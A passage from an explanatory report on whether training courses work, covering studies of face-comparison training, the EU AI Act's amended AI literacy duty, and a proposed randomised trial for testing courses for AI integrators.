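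The study of the half-day course probably didn't miss a small benefit. Depending on the test, the data were between 5 and 14 times more likely if the course did nothing than if it improved accuracy. Yet 93% of the agency's staff believed they had improved, compared with 31% of the control group. Someone who says after a course that they would now decide differently, as Officer Jager did in Reno, may be sincere and still perform no better.

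After the three-day course, trainees scored 93% on a standard test with good pictures, but only 72% on pictures resembling their casework, compared with 71% for the students. Towler and colleagues suggest the course taught people to compare small details, which poor pictures don't show. The retest came the day after the course, so it could not show whether skill improves with practice or whether any gains fade.

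Some courses also omitted facts that could have corrected trainees' beliefs. Fewer than half of the 11 told trainees that comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only two mentioned studies of error rates. If a course omits these facts but makes officers more confident, they could become more willing to trust their own comparison of a suspect with a candidate from a face search.

Training with different content can work better. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, a later paper on face comparison, reports that Towler and colleagues then developed a course based on what expert examiners look at. It taught novices to concentrate on ears and on marks such as scars and moles, and improved their accuracy by 6%, almost half of the experts' advantage. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* attributes that advantage to rigorous training and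 experience rather than innate ability alone. Towler and colleagues were less sure, because people with a talent for faces may be more likely to become examiners.

These courses mostly taught a visual skill, which may be harder to acquire than a fact. A detective could learn in a few minutes that a search of 500,000 faces can produce five innocent candidates, without getting any better at comparing faces. Short lessons about AI components might therefore still work, despite these poor results. But the results do show that an organisation can use a course for years, and its trainees can approve of it, without anyone knowing whether it works.

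### The EU's AI literacy duty

The EU has made some form of training a legal matter for almost every organisation that supplies or uses AI. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required these organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened that duty, and organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They must consider these people's technical knowledge, the context in which they will use the systems, and the people affected, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

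The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It was a compromise. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that EU governments had wanted a purely voluntary approach and the European Parliament a more prescriptive one. The regulation cites the burden on organisations, especially smaller ones, to justify the weaker duty.

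Article 4 also applies to systems that are not high-risk, so it can cover an integrator who would never receive the instructions for use that the Act requires for high-risk systems. It also calls for more than documents. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written before the amendment, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". A general talk about chatbots would not suit an integrator who sets a matcher's threshold, but the amended article doesn't require the employer to test whether the integrator learned anything useful from it.

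Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 calls for. They attribute this to three gaps. Employers mostly train people to be productive, while the law concerns how systems fail. Course sellers face no minimum standard. The validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public, not for people in particular jobs.

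Velasco and colleagues propose matching the depth of training to how a person's work involves AI. Everyone would learn that AI output can be wrong, people who use a system at work would learn how it fails and how to check it, and those who oversee high-risk systems would have to demonstrate competence. Velasco and colleagues advise against certificates until a reliable test exists, because a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous. Their scheme has not been tested either, and its tiers cover using and overseeing systems more than building them. An integrator who connects a matcher to a refund system would need technical material that the proposal doesn't set out.

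### How to test a course for integrators

There is good evidence that short courses in comparing faces fail, but too little to say the same of training meant to correct beliefs about AI components. A few studies show that people explain models better soon after a lesson, and one suggests that school students used a model more carefully two days later. None followed integrators back to work. Employers still can't rely on an untested course just because nobody has shown that it fails.

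The missing trial would not have to be elaborate. Suppose an employer randomly assigns 100 integrators to the threshold exercise now and another 100 to take it later. A month after the first group's lesson, all 200 design a feature that handles cancellation requests, and reviewers who don't know who has had the lesson check each design for a safeguard against reversed meanings. If 50 of the trained integrators and 30 of the others include one, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about

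$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{100}}\approx0.13,$$

or 13 points. With 15 people divided between the groups, as many as *Prompt Coach* had in total, the margin would be nearly 50 points, so even a useful course could appear to do nothing.

The reviewers should also check the integrators' reasons for their designs. Some may add a confirmation step because the instructor recommended one, without understanding why relying on the score is unsafe. Their first product would be safer, but they might make the same mistake when they use a matcher to grade answers or merge patient records. An employer that already plans to train all its integrators could run this trial at little extra cost by randomly choosing which teams to train first.
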